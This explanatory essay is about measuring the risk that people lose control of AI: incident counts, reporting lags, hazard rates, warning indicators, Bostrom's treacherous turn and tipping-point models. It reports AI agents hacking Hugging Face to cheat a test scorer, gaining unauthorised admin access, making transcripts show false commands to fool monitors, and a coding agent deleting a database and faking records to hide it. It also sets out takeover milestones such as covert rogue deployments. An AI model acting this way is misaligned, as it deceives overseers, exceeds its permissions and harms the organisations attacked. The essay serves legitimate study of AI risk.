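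The sample would have to be large. If one session in 10,000 contains a serious incident, a sample of 100,000 sessions will contain about 10 such sessions, give or take 3, and a doubling of the true rate would be hard to tell from chance. In a sample of a million sessions, the same doubling would raise the expected number from 100 to 200, which is far too big a change to be chance.

Even a fixed sample could give misleading results if the work changed. People give newer models longer tasks and more access, so a session in December may offer more opportunities for misbehaviour than one in June. Analysts would need to compare similar tasks. Newer models may also be better at hiding misbehaviour, so the company should keep planting known incidents to check that its monitor still catches the same share.

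METR has called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to search training data for similar behaviour. A log alone would contain only the incidents someone had caught, but this search would help show how common the behaviour was before anyone noticed it.

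### How old the news is

The delay argument depends on a lag as well as a growth rate, and incidents provide lags. The table gives dates for four cases from 2026. One involved OpenAI's agents and a web portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Another is a set of three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to several organisations' systems during tests. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, also mentions these three incidents.

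| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Age at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | from 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | from April | unknown | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | unknown | about 19 September | about 16–20 weeks |

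Only the first two rows give a detection lag. It was 44 to 74 days for the Medicare portal, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the incident, and 9 days for Hugging Face, which announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced it. For the other two cases, we know how long after the incident it was disclosed, but the developers could have known for months or only for days by then. Treating the disclosure date as the discovery date could make a company's monitoring look much slower than it was.

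A reporting delay shows only how old the information is. Estimating how many more incidents have happened since also requires a growth rate. When OpenAI told the government about the Medicare incident, the information was 84 days old. If the incident was a one-off, no others were hidden. If similar incidents were happening once a week, there had been about 12 more. If they were doubling every 52 days, as the centre's count did for a while, the true level was about three times the level in June.

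With many dated incidents, researchers could make a better estimate even without knowing the growth rate. Health agencies calculate what share of past cases reached them within one week, two weeks and so on, and use those shares to estimate recent totals. If 40% of AI incidents came to light within three months, and investigators in October knew of 20 from July, the total for July would probably be about 50. But two detection lags are far too few to work out such shares, and the method leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

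The average of the known lags is also likely to be too low. Suppose half of all incidents come to light after a month and the other half after a year. In October 2026, every known incident from 2026 would have a lag of one month, although the true average would be six and a half months.

Legal deadlines limit only part of the delay. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of becoming aware of them, so a company that took two months to notice an incident could still meet the deadline. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that emergency responders may need the information within hours or even minutes.

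### Watching for signs instead of a rate

Officials who can't estimate a growth rate can still watch for warning signs. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed doing this with "indications and warning", a method that American analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Analysts first list indicators, things that would probably happen before an attack. Then they look for indications, evidence that one of those things is happening.

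The institute lists seven indicators of AI loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. Its warning level rises when these appear outside the laboratory, recur in different deployments or occur together. For example, two indicators in the same system can point to level 3, and three or more in a single case can point to level 4.

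Unlike counting, this approach can treat a single well-documented case as an indication, so analysts don't need to know what share of cases they are missing. Organisations can also agree in advance how to respond. If OpenAI had required staff to stop a test whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to an administrator account, its on-call staff would have had less discretion to let the evaluation continue after the alert in June 2026. The institute has not attached such rules to its levels and has left practical measures to later publications.

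However, the institute reports that each of the seven signs has already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems. A sign that is already present can give further warning only if analysts track how often it occurs or how severe it is, and the four factors also affect counts of how often it occurs. Level 3 can depend on signs appearing "with greater frequency", and level 4 on "widespread" incidents, so the warning level could rise because more people were looking.

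The levels are also hard to apply to a particular case. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database against instructions, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and falsely claimed the deletion was irreversible. The institute links this case to three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Together with the concealment and measurable harm, these meet most of the description of level 4. But the case was also an isolated incident, which matches the description of level 2, so two analysts could reasonably rate it two levels apart. The institute takes no position on the current level.

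The Cold War comparison has limits too. Analysts knew that certain signs had to precede an invasion, because an army can't invade without moving its troops. Nobody has shown that any of the seven indicators must visibly appear before people lose control of AI. The institute accepts that loss of control could happen in ways nobody foresaw. It also warns that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

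Severity may be more useful to track than frequency. METR grades its incidents by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop them. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined deception with unauthorized actions, and 5 included steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. An incident that routine monitoring could not have caught would be an important warning, however many milder ones people reported that month. It might also take the longest to discover, so investigators would have to look for it deliberately, such as by comparing agents' logs with separate records of network traffic.

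## A sudden takeover with no growth beforehand

An AI system that could evade every routine check might also avoid causing any incident until it was ready to act. There would then be no cases to count, and better reporting wouldn't help. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story in which this happens. Driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake, but smarter systems make fewer mistakes, so people conclude from good statistics that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sealed environment and find that it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out and it takes over.

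In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates more reliably as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it pursues its own aims without warning. Anyone counting harmful acts would accurately record a decline until the day of the takeover. There are hints of the same pattern today. The essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that public models do what people want so consistently that they give a false impression of being aligned.

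An AI may deceive its developers for reasons other than its own survival. Bostrom suggests that an AI might expect its developers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the failure would trust its successor more. In another of his examples, the AI isn't deceptive at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does useful work for years before realising that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. A perfect inspection of its intentions a week earlier would have found no plan, because it hadn't formed one yet.

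The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) expected critics to attack the reasoning in this part of Bostrom's book. His argument only needs good behaviour to be weak evidence of safety, though a natural complaint is that he seems to treat it as a sign of danger. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that an AI is treacherous, and it passes 1,000 tests. If a treacherous AI would also pass them all, the chance is still 10%. If a treacherous AI would have a 1% chance of failing each test, the chance falls to about one in 200,000. So the argument depends on how often a treacherous AI would make mistakes, which we can't learn from seeing an AI pass tests.

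### When an AI would stop waiting

We can express the AI's choice as a simple calculation. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now, and let S, F and C be the values it places on success, failure and continued cooperation. It acts when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C.

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and cooperation 90, it attempts a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%. That chance could rise from 1% to 89% over several years without a single attempt, and people can't observe the rise.

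An AI with little to lose would act much sooner. If cooperation were worth only 5, it would act as soon as its chance of success passed 5%, and most attempts at those odds would fail where people could see them.

Some of the agents in the July attack reasoned roughly like this, though about a test score rather than a takeover. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes agents that had seen a forged answer, called themselves "poisoned" and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Other agents pressed one of them to risk the rest of its run on an experiment that would help the group. It agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which expected its existing cheat to work, backed out of a similar experiment.

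### The decisive day may come earlier

Even a sudden takeover might come long after people had lost the chance to prevent it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer significantly do so.

He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers will soon build and release their own. AI conquest can no longer be prevented, though it might take years. In the second, many limited AI systems are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments no longer take warnings seriously.

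This argument requires an estimate of how long a response would take, but not a growth rate. If AI would take over at the end of 2029, and agreeing on and installing adequate safeguards takes 18 months, people have to start that work by the middle of 2028. Starting a month later would be too late, even if every measurement that month was up to date and showed nothing wrong.

The point of no return is close to what loss of control means here, since people could by then no longer stop or reverse what was coming. But it is very hard to tell whether it has passed, because we would have to know what people could still achieve if they tried, and a failed attempt might only show that they hadn't tried hard enough. Kokotajlo also allows that influence over the future may fade over several years, and may already have begun to. His second example could happen that way, through gradual delegation.

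### What a delay hides when nothing grows

If an event happens all at once, the hazard rate replaces the growth rate. Suppose that the hazard rate of a takeover is a constant 2% a month, and that people would take six months to notice its early, covert stage. The chance that it has already begun is

1 − 0.98^6 = 0.114, or about 11%.

The 11% is the probability that a takeover has happened in the past six months, not a factor by which six-month-old information understates the current level. In the other 89% of cases nothing has happened, and the old information is still exactly right. The table compares this with a quantity that doubles every four months.

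| Delay | Chance that the event has already happened | Hidden factor under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 11% | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 22% | 8 |
| 24 months | 38% | 64 |

A longer delay is worse in both columns, but the chance rises less and less steeply because it can't exceed 100%. Cutting the delay from six months to one would reduce the chance from 11% to 2%. That reduction would be much more valuable if people could still reverse a takeover in its first months.

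The 2% is invented, and we can't replace it with a measured figure because the event has never happened. Suppose that capable agents have been in use for three years without a takeover. That record is statistically compatible with any constant hazard rate from zero to about 8% a month. Ruling out a rate of 2% a month would take more than twelve years without a takeover.

There is also little reason to expect a constant rate. In Bostrom's story the hazard rate is zero while the AI is weak, so years without a takeover during that period provide no information about the risk once the AI is stronger. A rate that rises with capability would also make old estimates too low. If the rate was 2% a month six months ago and has doubled every four months since, the chance that a takeover has already happened is about 19%, compared with 11% if the rate had stayed constant.

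### Losing stability without moving

Some systems show warning signs before they change suddenly, even though the quantity people usually watch barely changes. A tipping point is an abrupt shift that occurs when a system loses stability or can't keep up with changing conditions.

Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, starts from a standard model of a population that dies out if it becomes too small. If X is the number of fish in a lake, then

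dX/dt = c × X × (K − X) × (X − a),

where K is the number the lake can support, a is the threshold below which the population dies out, and c sets the speed. Suppose K is 1,000 and the lake is full. If pollution slowly raises the threshold from 100 to 900, the number of fish stays at 1,000 the whole time, and yearly counts show a flat line. But the population recovers from a small loss at a rate proportional to K − a, which has fallen from 900 to 100. If ten fish die, the population now takes nine times as long to recover. A loss of 150 fish, once harmless, would now wipe it out.

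This slower recovery from small shocks is the usual warning sign, known as critical slowing down. Chance events disturb most systems all the time, so scientists don't have to cause the shocks. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* that when recovery slows, each measurement in ordinary data resembles the previous one more closely and the fluctuations get larger.

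The sign can fail when conditions change too fast. Suppose somebody has just put 500 fish into the same lake while the threshold is 100. If the threshold rises to 900 over many generations, the population has time to grow to nearly 1,000 and survives. If it rises to the same level in a few weeks, it passes the number of fish in the lake and they die out. A full lake would have been stable at every moment, so a test of its stability would have given no warning, but the fish couldn't multiply fast enough to fill it. In Yoshioka's own version of the model, extinction depends on the accumulated effect of the threshold over time, not on its value at any one moment. A single large shock can also push a stable population below the threshold, with no slowing down beforehand.

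Nathaniel and colleagues simulated tipping caused by fast change and found that the standard warning signs often appeared whether or not the system tipped. They did better with an indicator that also accounts for the changing conditions and responds when the system fails to keep up with them. For AI, such an indicator would have to track the margin between capability and safeguards, because measuring only current stability could miss the danger.

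### A small shock to human control

For human control of AI, a small shock might be an agent that exceeds its permissions. The recovery time would be how long people took to stop the agent and undo what it did. If recovery from similar incidents took two days one year, four the next and eight the year after, control could be losing stability even if the number of incidents never changed.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to measure recovery. The company locked out the last agents after two days. But the agents had built what the company's technical report called a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. Most of the agents had already stopped running for unknown reasons, so the two days partly reflect luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack did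 no major damage to Hugging Face, but that a similar one on a more critical target with weaker security might have done far more.

OpenAI's recovery later that month was quicker in one respect. Agents that gained administrator access to one of its clusters were so conspicuous that they set off an alarm on 19 July, and staff soon shut them down. But the two recoveries involved different defenders, targets and models, so we can't tell from them whether recovery is slowing. It's unclear whether anyone has tracked recovery times over a long series of comparable shocks. A company could do this by releasing a harmless test agent into its own systems every month, without telling the security team, and timing how long the team took to find it, stop it and reverse its changes.

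A treacherous AI could make these measurements worthless. It would have good reason to let people recover quickly from small shocks, since fast recoveries would make them more confident and more willing to give it access. Biologists don't have this problem when they measure recovery in fish, because fish can't adjust how fast they recover in order to mislead anyone.

### More than halfway to takeover?

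When there is no growth rate to measure, people sometimes describe how close a takeover is as a distance. After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her reasons. She expects a takeover to begin inside an AI company, and she was struck by the scale of the attack, how well the agents cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their goals were, and how deceptive they were. She thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to try hard to maintain a covert "rogue deployment", and she expects leading agents to be capable of this within six months.

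Such a deployment could then grow as AI research advances. In Cotra's account, 100 to 10,000 unnoticed agents might keep a small share of a company's computing power. Each time the company finished a new model, they could invite it to join them, or poison its training data if they had enough access. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to AI systems, and the hidden agents would eventually control the development of their successors.

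Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first of these steps. Her phrase "more than 50% of the way" describes progress along a scale, not a probability, and she doesn't give the scale's units. Her starting point seems to be the cheating that people knew of six months earlier, mostly by single agents. Even with both ends fixed, the halfway point depends on the scale. If a takeover needed a million times as much of something as agents had at the start, they would have made about half the necessary doublings when they had a thousand times as much. They would then have only 0.1% of the final amount.

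Her claim makes more sense as an ordering of milestones. The list below follows her account of how a takeover might happen.

| Milestone | Reached by the end of July 2026, according to later reports |
|---|---|
| Separate agents communicate without permission | Yes |
| They pursue a shared goal that outlasts any one agent's run | Yes |
| They control computers outside their company | Yes, briefly |
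| They gain administrator access inside their company | Yes, at OpenAI |
| They start agents that nobody at the company knows about | No evidence |
| Later models join or continue their work | In part |
| They control the company's AI development | No |
| They seize power beyond the company | No |

Four of the eight milestones have clearly happened. Merging the last two would change the count to four of seven, or 57%, and splitting each of them in two would change it to four of ten. The percentage is arbitrary because it depends on how the list is divided, but the milestones do have a real order, and agents had passed several of the early ones. The sixth entry is partly true because the agents of 19 July ran on a different model and built on notes left by earlier agents.

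Others give reasons to take the early milestones seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI (2026) that AI systems may be better than people at coordinating, and much faster. Redwood Research argues that unsanctioned coordination among today's models could make a later takeover possible, for instance by leaving a lasting foothold inside a company, even if those models mostly think short-term.

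The fifth milestone is the least certain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, points out that the public evidence is compatible with agents having set up a lasting hidden deployment at OpenAI after 12 July. He doubts they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. This is a good argument against a hidden deployment by agents as conspicuous as those of 19 July, but a weak one against a deployment by patient agents.

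The remaining milestones may also be much harder than the first four, so we can infer little from the first half of the list about when agents will reach the rest, or whether they ever will.

### Would smaller failures come first?

Many people expect clumsy, limited attempts long before a successful takeover, and the July attack partly supports this view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the AI broke into another company to cheat on a test. AIs had cheated on tests before, so the attack was a larger and more dangerous version of a known problem. Platformer reports that OpenAI responded with changes to its infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

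Another, more general reason to expect early failures is that a treacherous turn without warning requires every AI that might attempt a takeover to judge its chances well and wait. Companies run tens of thousands of agents at a time, in very different situations, and some will misjudge the odds or have little to lose by acting early.

Failed attempts would also help people estimate the hazard rate. Investigators could count the attempts they found, but they would have to judge how likely each one was to succeed. If they found two serious attempts a month and gave each a 1% chance of success, they would estimate the hazard rate at about 2% a month.

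Cotra replies that the July attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Its agents paid little attention to people, which she thinks was probably an accident of their situation. They had read that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, so they set out to fool the scorer. More than a dozen of them developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and at least 96 transcripts contain this trick. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they expected. If they had read that people would check the transcripts, they might have put the same effort into deceiving people, for example by watching the company's Slack messages for signs of suspicion.

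She also warns that the response to small failures can hide later ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cheating in a training run, and the company deletes those attempts and carries on. Training still rewards the 10% that escaped, so the next model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The same thing can happen more slowly when a company retires a model that misbehaved and tries a slightly different training method, which may hide the problem without fixing it. Small failures would give reliable warning only if developers removed their causes.

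Early failures are therefore likely, but we can't count on them to continue until a takeover. A fall in incidents could mean that models had become safer or that they had become better at hiding misbehaviour. To tell the difference, testers could compare how models behave in situations they recognise as tests and in situations they take to be real and unobserved. If misbehaviour fell from 4% to 1% in both, the models would probably be safer. If it fell to 1% in recognised tests but stayed at 4% in the other situations, that would be the pattern Bostrom described. The comparison wouldn't work for a model that always assumed someone was watching.

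The first hidden deployment that investigators find would also be strong evidence about whether smaller failures will give warning. If it was a few hours old and had left obvious traces, and later ones were only slightly better hidden, people could expect further warnings and use them to improve their defences. If it had been running for months behind altered logs and somebody found it only by chance, smaller failures would already be going undetected.
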